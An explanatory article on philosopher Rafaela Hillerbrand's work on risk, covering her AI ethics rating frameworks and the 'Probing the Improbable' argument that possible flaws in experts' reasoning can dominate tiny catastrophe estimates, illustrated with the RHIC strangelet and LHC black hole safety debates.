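# Rafaela Hillerbrand on uncertainty and low-probability catastrophic risks

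## Hillerbrand's career and the ideas her work on risk starts from

Rafaela Hillerbrand is a physicist and philosopher who holds a chair in the ethics of technology and the philosophy of science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. She writes about what people who have to act on scientific predictions can learn from them, including when the predictions come without reliable probabilities. Her best-known argument appeared in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), a paper she wrote with Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. It concerns low-probability high-stakes risks, which are very unlikely events that would do enormous harm, such as killing billions of people. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause such a disaster. Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg argue that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw somewhere in the physicists' reasoning,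 the one-in-a-billion figure is a poor guide to the danger.

Hillerbrand studied physics and philosophy, both of which this argument requires, at Erlangen from 1995 to 2001. According to *Rafaela Hillerbrand*, a profile by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, she also made two long research visits to the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion experiment at Culham in England. She received a doctorate in philosophy from Erlangen in 2003, for a thesis on the ethics of technology, and one in theoretical physics from Münster in 2007.

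By then she was already in Oxford. Her CV on the website of ITAS, her present institute (*Prof. Dr. Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*), lists her as a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2006 to 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival, and Ord and Sandberg also worked there. Hillerbrand studied how to decide well, and what one can claim to know, when outcomes are uncertain.

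From 2009 to 2012 she led a research group on the ethics of energy technology at Aachen. Nuclear power is a standard case of a small probability of very large damage. In 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, she advised the German ethics commission on safe energy supply under Klaus Töpfer. She also advised policymakers in Austria and Switzerland. She moved to Delft in 2012, where she worked on the reliability of models in science and engineering, and to Karlsruhe in 2015. 4TU describes the common theme of her work as "the prospect and limits of quantitative approaches in the sciences" and the question of how ethical or political decisions can take account of information that isn't quantified.

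### Risk, uncertainty and two rules for choosing

Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk from decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a taxi to catch a flight. She has taken this train on 200 winter mornings, and it came too late on 10 of them. She is deciding under risk, because she knows what might happen and can put the probability of a late train at 1 in 20. In a city where the railway line opened yesterday, the same things might happen, but she would be deciding under uncertainty because she would have no record from which to estimate a probability.

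The traveller could still put a number on her hunch. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly someone believes that something is true or will happen. One way to find it is to ask which bets the person would accept. If the traveller would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays one euro when the train is late, her subjective probability is 10%. Another passenger who knows just as little might settle on 15%, and there is no record that could show either of them to be wrong. Some theorists accept such numbers and treat every decision as one under risk. Hillerbrand's papers on climate models deal with unquantified uncertainty, which is doubt about a prediction when nobody has expressed that doubt as a probability, and perhaps nobody can.

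A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. To get it, divide the probability that both are the case by the probability of the condition. On the old line, snow fell on 20 of the 200 mornings, and the train was late on 5 of those 20, so the probability of a late train given snow is 1/4. On the other 180 mornings it was late 5 times, which makes 1/36. Weighting each figure by how often its condition occurs gives back the overall probability:

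P(late) = P(late | snow) × P(snow) + P(late | no snow) × P(no snow) = 1/4 × 1/10 + 1/36 × 9/10 = 1/20

Half of the risk comes from a tenth of the mornings. "Probing the Improbable" splits the probability of a catastrophe in a similar way, according to whether the argument behind the estimate is sound or flawed.

Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Say the train costs 10 euros, the taxi costs 60 and is always on time, and a missed flight costs 400. If the traveller cares only about money, the train has an expected cost of 10 + 1/20 × 400 = 30 euros, and she should take it. If she wakes up to snow, the train's expected cost rises to 110 euros and she should take the taxi. Neelke Doorn (2012) notes in a review of the *Handbook of Risk Theory* that Hillerbrand and her fellow editors describe maximising expected utility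 as the mainstream account of rational choice. On their account, the values come from the decision maker's desires and the probabilities from the decision maker's beliefs. The rule can therefore be used almost anywhere, but its result can depend on beliefs that the evidence doesn't settle. On the new railway line, the traveller who believes in a 10% chance of missing her flight expects the train to cost her 50 euros and boards it, while the passenger who believes in 15% expects it to cost 70 and calls a taxi. The taxi becomes the better choice above 12.5%, and neither of them has evidence about whether the true probability is above or below that.

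The precautionary principle can be applied without knowing a probability. In its mild versions, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Hillerbrand examines a strong version, which requires choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The train could cost the traveller as much as 410 euros and the taxi at most 60, so she takes the taxi. She would also take it if the train had been late only once in ten thousand mornings, which looks like a poor way to spend 50 euros. If she also considers the possibility of a fatal taxi crash, the rule no longer favours the taxi.

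### The *Handbook of Risk Theory*

Hillerbrand edited the *Handbook* with three other philosophers, Sabine Roeser, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson. Springer published it in January 2012, in two volumes with 46 chapters and 1,187 pages. It has six parts:

1. General issues in risk theory, with chapters on the concepts of risk and safety and on levels of uncertainty.
2. Specific risks, among them forensic evidence, transport, nuclear waste and volcanoes.
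3. Decision theory and risk, on how it would be rational to choose.
4. Risk perception, on how people in fact choose, with much psychology and anthropology.
5. Risk ethics.
6. Risk in society, on how governments and institutions manage risks.

Hillerbrand is the sole author of chapter 13, "Climate Change as Risk?", in the part on specific risks, according to the chapter list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. She wrote the introduction with her three co-editors.

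The book goes furthest beyond numbers in its part on ethics. The editors hold that risk is partly a qualitative and moral notion, and the chapters there deal with trust, responsibility, justice and when a risk is morally acceptable. A probability and a damage figure leave some of this out. Suppose two chemical plants each have the same small chance of poisoning the same number of people. If the neighbours of one agreed to its construction and share in its profits, while the neighbours of the other learned of it only after the first leak, most people would judge the two cases differently. Expected utility could account for that difference only if someone built consent and fairness into the values of the outcomes.

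Doorn called the book an excellent handbook with leading contributors and careful editing, and thought many of its chapters suitable for graduate courses. She singled out Louis Eeckhoudt and Henri Loubergé's survey of the economics of risk, and found the decision theory chapters more technical than the rest but indispensable. Her one serious complaint was about the part on risk perception. An authority can use research on how people perceive risks to explain a danger honestly, but also to win support for a risky decision already taken. Doorn called it "an unfortunate omission" that none of the contributions mentions this moral problem. Her complaint deserves some weight because it applies the editors' own view of risk to their book. Her praise is less independent, because she worked at the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, where Roeser was managing director, according to Springer's page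 for the *Handbook of Risk Theory*.

### Two frameworks for AI ethics

In Karlsruhe, Hillerbrand has also worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence, where she has helped build rating systems. She and sixteen others wrote the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report led by the German electrical engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. Well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines existed by then. Nearly all named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency, but it was unclear how a company should put these into practice or how an inspector could check that it had.

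The group's answer is the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables, each more concrete than the one before. In an example from the model's 2022 revision, the value is transparency and one criterion for it is documentation of how the AI system operates. An indicator is a question about the criterion, such as whether the system's characteristics are documented, and the observables are the possible answers, graded from good to bad. The group uses the grades for a label modelled on the energy efficiency label, with a letter from A to G for each of six values: justice, environmental sustainability, accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. The group advises against averaging the grades. Testing a system for bias achieves nothing if developers don't act on the bias they find, so a good grade for testing should not make up for a bad grade for acting on the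 results.

A system gets the same label whatever people use it for, so the report adds a risk matrix to account for the use. Its two axes are how much harm the system could do and how far the people affected depend on its decision. The second axis covers whether a human stands between the machine and the outcome, whether people can switch to another system, and whether they can challenge a decision. The same recommendation algorithm scores low on both axes when it picks clothing advertisements and high on both when it controls access to medicines. The matrix has five classes, from class 0, where no rating is necessary, to class 4, where the group would forbid AI components altogether. The group gives autonomous weapons as an example of class 4.

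In explaining the matrix, the AI Ethics Impact Group briefly objects to measuring harm by multiplying damage by probability, because this would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. The objection is not strong, since the two products are equal only if the accident is worse than a soaking by exactly the factor by which it is less likely, and hardly anyone would rate a nuclear accident so mildly. The group gives a better second reason, that very large damage can threaten people's ability to act at all and such risks are unacceptable. This is close to the strong precautionary principle. But the passage is poor evidence of Hillerbrand's own opinion, since the matrix came mainly from Tobias Krafft and his colleagues at Kaiserslautern.

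Hillerbrand's part in the second framework is easier to identify because it has only three authors, all at KIT. In *Implementing AI Ethics*, Désirée Martin, Michael W. Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) insert principles between values and criteria, turning VCIO into VPCIO. They define a value as a desirable state, something good, and a principle as a guide to action that concerns what is right. They recognise three values, well-being, justice and understanding, and reclassify transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability as principles. They developed the model for a robot that searches for radioactive hazards ahead of emergency crews, then tried it on a program that swaps faces in photographs. One of their new criteria, under transparency, concerns uncertainties in the robot's detection process.

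Martin and colleagues use the two cases mainly to learn about indicators so important that a bad answer on one fails the whole criterion. In the earlier version, only the lowest grade, G, had that effect. They argue that for a rescue robot a D may already be too low, and that failing the criterion may have to mean failing the whole value it belongs to. They imagine a robot that detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and everyone else with 95%. Because lives depend on detection, the robot fails on justice as a whole, however well it does on other criteria. A face-swapping program with a similar bias, which people use for private amusement, might keep a middling grade for justice provided the label shows the low score for non-discrimination. The rating itself thus takes into account how a system is used, which the 2020 report had left to the risk matrix. The figures are invented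 to show how the grading works, and whether highly rated systems do less harm in practice remains an open question.

Neither framework is about machines that might escape human control. Hillerbrand has made no known public statement on superintelligence or on a catastrophe caused by AI, and it would be wrong to credit her with a view on either. ITAS's long list of her publications and talks has no title on these subjects. The institute runs a project on uncontrollable AI as an existential risk, but that isn't evidence of her views.

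Hillerbrand comes closest to a statement on AI risk in *Designing AI and Digital Technologies for Humanity* (2022), the slides for a talk she gave in Vienna to the heads of European universities of technology. She observes that much of the debate is about some future form of AI, and sets that debate aside because current and foreseeable systems are the urgent matter for such universities. She chose this focus for one audience, so it doesn't show how dangerous she thinks later systems could be. Her list of risks includes privacy violations, deepfakes, autonomous weapons, attacks on the electricity grid, volatile stock markets, job losses and entrenched social injustice. She sorts them into misuse and unintended consequences, a division she thinks fits any technology. She finds AI distinctive because it helps people cope with complexity, for instance in forecasting natural hazards, but also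 adds complexity because its workings are so hard to see into. She therefore wants engineers to learn to spot ethical problems while they are still designing the system.

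## How a flaw in the reasoning can outweigh a tiny risk estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in the preprint of *Probing the Improbable*, call it naïve to adopt a safety report's one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe as one's own estimate. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The experts behind the report can allow for the failure of one part of the argument, for example by proving the same point in two ways. But they can't fully allow for a mistake in the argument as a whole, because that would require a further argument, which might also be flawed.

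Write X for the catastrophe and A for the case in which the argument is sound. The safety report gives P(X | A), and the reader needs P(X). The two are related in the same way as the train's delays on snowy mornings and its delays overall:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The reader therefore has to estimate the chance of argument failure, P(not A), and the chance of catastrophe if the argument has failed, P(X | not A). In the paper's example the argument looks very solid, and both numbers are one in a thousand:

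P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake. Even if a report calls a catastrophe impossible, making P(X | A) zero, P(X) can still be above zero because the report's argument may be flawed.

The correction matters only when the estimate is tiny and the stakes are huge. An extra 0.001% raises a 10% risk to 10.001%, but it doubles a 0.001% risk. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths, whereas the same extra chance of a house fire does not justify a second analysis.

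Since the equation follows from the axioms of probability, a critic can dispute only the numbers put into it. P(X | not A) is the harder one to estimate, and Ord and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. The table holds the chance of a flaw fixed at one in a thousand and the experts' risk estimate at one in a billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Compared with the experts' figure |
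|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 times as high |
| 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times as high |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | twice as high |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | the same |

A reader can thus agree that one such argument in a thousand is flawed and still find that the correction only doubles the risk. P(X | not A) is the probability one would assign to the catastrophe after learning only that this argument had failed, so it depends on the other reasons for thinking the danger remote. It also depends on what counts as a flaw. A wrong digit in a table may make an argument strictly unsound without affecting the danger. Anyone who counts such slips as flaws must raise P(not A) and lower P(X | not A). Perhaps nobody can defend any particular number here, in which case the doubt is an unquantified uncertainty of the kind Hillerbrand writes about elsewhere.

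### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly distinguish model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether their equations represent the system, from parameter uncertainty, doubt about the values they put in. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out errors in the background science, errors in the calculations, and mistakes people make unknowingly. They propose looking for flaws in three places instead.

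An estimate of the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth involves a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general science, here Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. Ord and colleagues also use the word for the accepted assumptions of a field, such as the efficient market hypothesis behind many economic models. The model applies the theory to the case. It contains the positions, velocities and masses of the two bodies, and decisions about whether to include the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculation derives the impact probability from the model.

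A theory or model is adequate if it can predict the relevant features as precisely as the question requires, even if it isn't strictly correct. Newtonian mechanics is often adequate for moving bodies but clearly inadequate for the electrons in an atom. A climate model that gives only global temperature and rainfall may answer some questions, but working out how future generations will live requires local figures.

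Write T and M for an adequate theory and model, and C for correct calculations. The probability that all three hold is

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The model's adequacy depends on the theory it comes from, which is why the formula uses P(M | T). Ord and colleagues treat the calculation as independent of both. That is roughly right, though a more realistic model often needs a longer calculation, which leaves more room for mistakes. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 500 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation. The argument then fails about once in 320 times, and an analyst with these numbers should check the model first. However, the formula breaks down only P(A). P(X | not A) remains a single unknown, although it probably differs by the kind of failure, since an arithmetic mistake may shift an estimate by some factor, while a wrong theory can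 remove every reason for believing it.

Ord and colleagues illustrate calculation errors with the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Such mistakes are easy to make when different groups do different steps of a calculation. The paper itself makes a harmless error by calling the spacecraft the Mars Climate *Observer* everywhere except in the reference list. Other errors are harmless until conditions become extreme. A standard search routine in the Java programming language had been in use for nine years before someone noticed that it failed on very large lists.

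Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 as their example of a model failure. They say the bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. All three give the actual yield as 15. The designers understood the nuclear physics but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. This is the most telling of the historical cases, because experts in a hard science were wrong even though they knew lives depended on the answer. But they were wrong by a factor of two or three, which would hardly matter in a one-in-a-billion estimate. The test is therefore better evidence that experts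 overlook things than that their oversights make risk estimates a thousand times too low.

Lord Kelvin made a larger error in the nineteenth century, when he calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues count this as a theory failure, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, but that diagnosis is probably wrong. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* traces the error to Kelvin's assumptions about how heat moves inside the planet. John Perry, one of his assistants, argued at the time that convection or some similar process could carry heat through the interior faster than Kelvin assumed. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also holds that Kelvin's main mistake was to neglect every means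 of heat transport except conduction. If so, Kelvin had the physics he needed and applied it badly, which is a model failure. The estimate was equally wrong either way, so the general argument still holds, but the case suggests that it can be hard to tell which part of an argument has failed, even a century later. Ord and colleagues also give clearer examples of theory failure, such as phlogiston, caloric theory, and the belief, which biologists held for more than 30 years, that humans have 48 chromosomes rather than 46.

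### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues begin their estimate of P(not A) with journal retractions. They cite a 2007 study by Cokol and colleagues, who found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 articles in the biomedical database MEDLINE. Cokol's group estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. On that basis, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic.

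Ord and colleagues also assumed that most retractions are due to honest error, based on a study that put the share at 62%. Later work contradicts this. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, examined all 2,047 articles listed as retracted in PubMed, using misconduct investigations as well as the journals' notices. They attributed 67.4% to misconduct and only 21.3% to error. Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, attributed 13.1% of 15,308 retracted medical papers to data errors without misconduct. *Probing the Improbable* expressly excludes fraud, so its range should shrink. With the error share from Fang and colleagues, the range becomes roughly 0.0002 to 0.002, which still includes one in a thousand.

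Raw retraction rates have risen since then. In *Mapping Academic Integrity*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 0.12% among nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024, with 0.035% in physics and 0.34% in computer science. For articles published in 2022, the overall rate was 0.43%. Systematic fraud, such as fake peer review and paper mills, accounts for most of the surge, so these figures are weaker support for the older adjusted range than they seem. If honest error accounts for the same share of retractions in physics as in medicine, journals retract only about one physics paper in 22,000 because of it. That is a minimum for the rate of such errors, because retractions "do not happen as often as they should," as Retraction Watch, which keeps a database of them, told the US Congress in April 2026.

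People who search papers for mistakes find far more of them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how to interpret the results. Human experts reviewed a sample of 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. In mathematics, Rivin (2025) reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6% across fields in *From Euler to Today*, and found errors in seven papers by Euler.

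Physics is closer to the risk estimates at issue, but the best evidence from it is a single case. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) translated a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the Standard Model into a language that lets a computer check every step. He had chosen the paper because he thought an error unlikely. Its main theorem turned out to be false, and he knew of no sign in twenty years of literature that anyone had suspected it. But the theorem fails only in a borderline case, and he expects little effect on later results. His finding suggests that serious errors are more common in physics than retractions indicate, and that many of them do little damage. Combining a P(not A) of 30% from the AI papers with a P(X | not A) of one in a thousand would be a mistake, because most of the flaws behind the 30% are very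 different from a flaw that hides a catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues use hospital dosing errors to estimate how often calculations go wrong. About 5% of drug administrations involve an error, and 15 to 40% of those errors concern the dose, so staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of administrations, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many orders of magnitude lower, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

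The hospital error rate doesn't transfer well to risk analysis. A dose is one short calculation done on a busy ward, while a risk analysis may contain a hundred calculations that several people check over months. If each calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a hundred is about 10%, but reviewers will catch some errors and others won't affect the conclusion. Together, the hospital data and the retractions make it reasonable to ask for special evidence before believing that an argument has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, but they don't help estimate P(X | not A).

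### Objections to the argument

If experts can be wrong, the danger might be smaller than they think as well as larger. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general but not for tiny estimates, where practically any other value would be higher. If experts estimate a risk of 10⁻⁹ and their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, P(X) can't fall below 0.999 × 10⁻⁹. Doubt can therefore lower their figure by at most a tenth of a percent, but could raise it as much as a millionfold. For a near-certain prediction, doubt can lower the figure appreciably but barely raise it. This establishes the direction of the correction, but its size remains unknown.

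Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, because any argument brought in to support the first may also be flawed, but they point out that an independent second argument reduces it. Suppose each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With P(X | not A) still at one in a thousand, the possibility of a double failure adds only 10⁻⁹ to the risk. But if both rest on a shared assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the added risk is at least 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues consider the remaining doubt acceptable once P(X | not A) × P(not A) is small enough for the stakes.

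The argument might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil could do this. Holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses balance out. This is convincing about pencils, but it shows that the formula isn't enough to make a decision. The formula gives the probability of catastrophe for one course of action, and a decision also requires the probability for the alternative. Someone also has to judge which mechanisms are plausible. A physicist who thinks a feared process in a particle collider is as fanciful as the deadly pencil will set P(X | not A) extremely low, and nothing in the formula can show that she is wrong.

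*Probing the Improbable* might itself contain a mistake. Its authors suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the experts' figure. The sum is correct, but it covers only the doubt that the whole method is mistaken, and it takes for granted that the method, if right, leads to one in a million. A reader who fully accepts the method but puts P(X | not A) at one in a million arrives at 2 × 10⁻⁹ instead.

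### Ways to make an argument more reliable

Analysts often try to be safe by using the most pessimistic values the data allow. Ord and colleagues consider this insufficient because pessimistic values in a bad model still give a bad estimate. The designers of Castle Bravo could have used the upper end of every range and still left out the lithium-7 reaction.

Ord and colleagues recommend testing predictions where possible. A model of a rare disaster may also predict how often smaller ones occur, and people can check that prediction by counting them. Such testing helps explain why some very small probabilities are trustworthy. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery without handling probabilities below one in a million. Every draw tests a lottery's odds. Testing is less useful for a disaster that has no smaller version.

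They think replication, having other people redo the work independently, is the most effective way to remove many errors. Computer proof-checking of the kind Tooby-Smith used now offers a stricter form of replication, and AI is making it easier. As Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) explain in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, a proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions capture the intended physics and whether the assumptions suit the system. In terms of the three-part split, proof-checking can bring P(C) close to 1 but doesn't establish that the theory or the model is adequate, so a flawless derivation from a model without lithium-7 would still pass.

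Independent theories and models that lead to the same probability protect against those other failures, but how much they protect depends on whether they fail in different places. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and review tools. The best single system missed 29 errors, and all the systems together missed seven. All seven were omissions, places where Litvak had deleted information, and an omission was also what went wrong at Castle Bravo. AI reviewers of psychology papers are only a loose comparison for physicists checking a safety report. Still, a fourfold reduction in missed errors is well short of the "several orders of magnitude" that Ord and colleagues think their remedies could achieve in many cases.

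Ord and colleagues' last proposal, which they take from Francesco Calogero, is to divide the experts into two teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team argues that the danger is real. This is meant to counter expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, which can affect protesters as much as advocates. Perry was something like a red team for Kelvin. He identified the weak point of Kelvin's calculation but failed to convince the scientific establishment. Ord and colleagues therefore have good reason to ask for repeated rounds of criticism, in which the teams revise their models and estimates.

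## The collider test case and how others have used the argument

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, mostly collides protons. Physicists had concluded that the chance of either collider destroying the Earth was tiny or zero.

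Critics feared three kinds of accident. A collision might create a strangelet, a clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strangelets are stable and can carry a negative charge, one might attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until the Earth had shrunk to a ball about 100 metres in radius. A collision might also set off vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough disturbance could create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. Finally, a collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallows the planet.

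Physicists usually answer with the cosmic ray argument. Fast particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can reach, and these bodies still exist. The argument's weak point is that collider products can be almost at rest, because the two beams meet head-on, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and its products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could do harm, and a black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

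### The strangelet bound for RHIC

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on and would leave slow strangelets behind. The galaxy's magnetic field would hold them in place until they ended up in newly forming stars. A star containing one would eventually explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could not raise that rate by more than half without being noticed. This implies that the chance of a RHIC collision making a dangerous strangelet is less than 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

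Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this derivation. If each step has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing a modelling or calculation mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the bound.

The 0.3% is the chance of a flaw, and a flaw would not by itself endanger anyone. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways such bounds could fail, but noted that none affected the theoretical reasons for doubting that negatively charged strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them. The Brookhaven safety review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied on established physical laws to call the disasters "firmly excluded". A reader who accepts the 0.3% can still believe that a flaw adds less risk than the bound already allows, but only by putting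 P(X | not A) below about one in 1.5 million. The reader would need the theoretical reasons to justify that much confidence.

The formula also tends to hide the difference between an estimate and an upper bound. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the figure for strangelets is an upper bound. The evidence shows that the risk is no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, and it is compatible with a risk of exactly zero. Doubt can hardly lower a tiny estimate, but when experts give only an upper bound, the best estimate may be far below it, and a flaw in their argument removes the bound without showing that the risk is higher.

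Kent nevertheless thought the bound too high. Over RHIC's planned ten years it allowed a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion, and he doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But Dar and colleagues had misread their own result when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also records that the first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, and that the reviewers withdrew the remark after he objected. These mistakes by capable physicists about what their numbers meant support the case for bringing in people from outside physics.

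### A gap in the cosmic ray argument

Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a further gap. People can only observe the universe from a planet that still exists. Even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets within 10,000 years, every observer would live on one of the long-surviving exceptions. The Earth's age is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

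Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using objects whose destruction would not have prevented people from existing. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as its light. For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that all these kinds of natural catastrophe together strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

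Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that physicists missed and Tegmark and Bostrom then fixed, though they add that the new figure depends on a complex model of planet formation. But in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent identified "a fundamental error" in the published fix. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet forms, so a late formation date gives no information about how common such disasters are. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. That seems to meet the objection, since a vacuum-decay bubble would ruin a region of space whether or not its planets had formed. Kent's other objection, which still stands, is that on the most cautious assumptions the Brookhaven review supports a safety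 factor of ten, not a thousand, which makes the bound 10⁻¹⁰.

So the safety argument had a gap, and the first attempt to close it contained an error. These two flaws are better evidence for a high P(not A) than the paper's general statistics on retractions, because they occurred in the kind of argument at issue. But neither was a new reason to think that RHIC was dangerous.

### Three layers of argument about black holes

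The argument that black holes posed no danger at the LHC changed repeatedly before the collider started. Johnson (2017) traces the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but nobody has observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory questioned it. Johnson overstates CERN's later change of position by saying that it stopped relying on Hawking radiation. CERN's 2008 report still used Hawking radiation but no longer depended on it alone.

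In the new work, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first argue that microscopic black holes decay, for reasons beyond Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would stop a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, their electric charge matters. Most would start out charged, because they form from charged quarks. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both still exist. Only neutral black holes could have passed through harmlessly, and the known process by which a black hole would lose its charge relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation.

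The third argument supposes that the black holes are stable and neutral anyway. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which gravity stops being affected by the extra dimensions. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, very dense stars that can stop even fast-moving black holes, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star.

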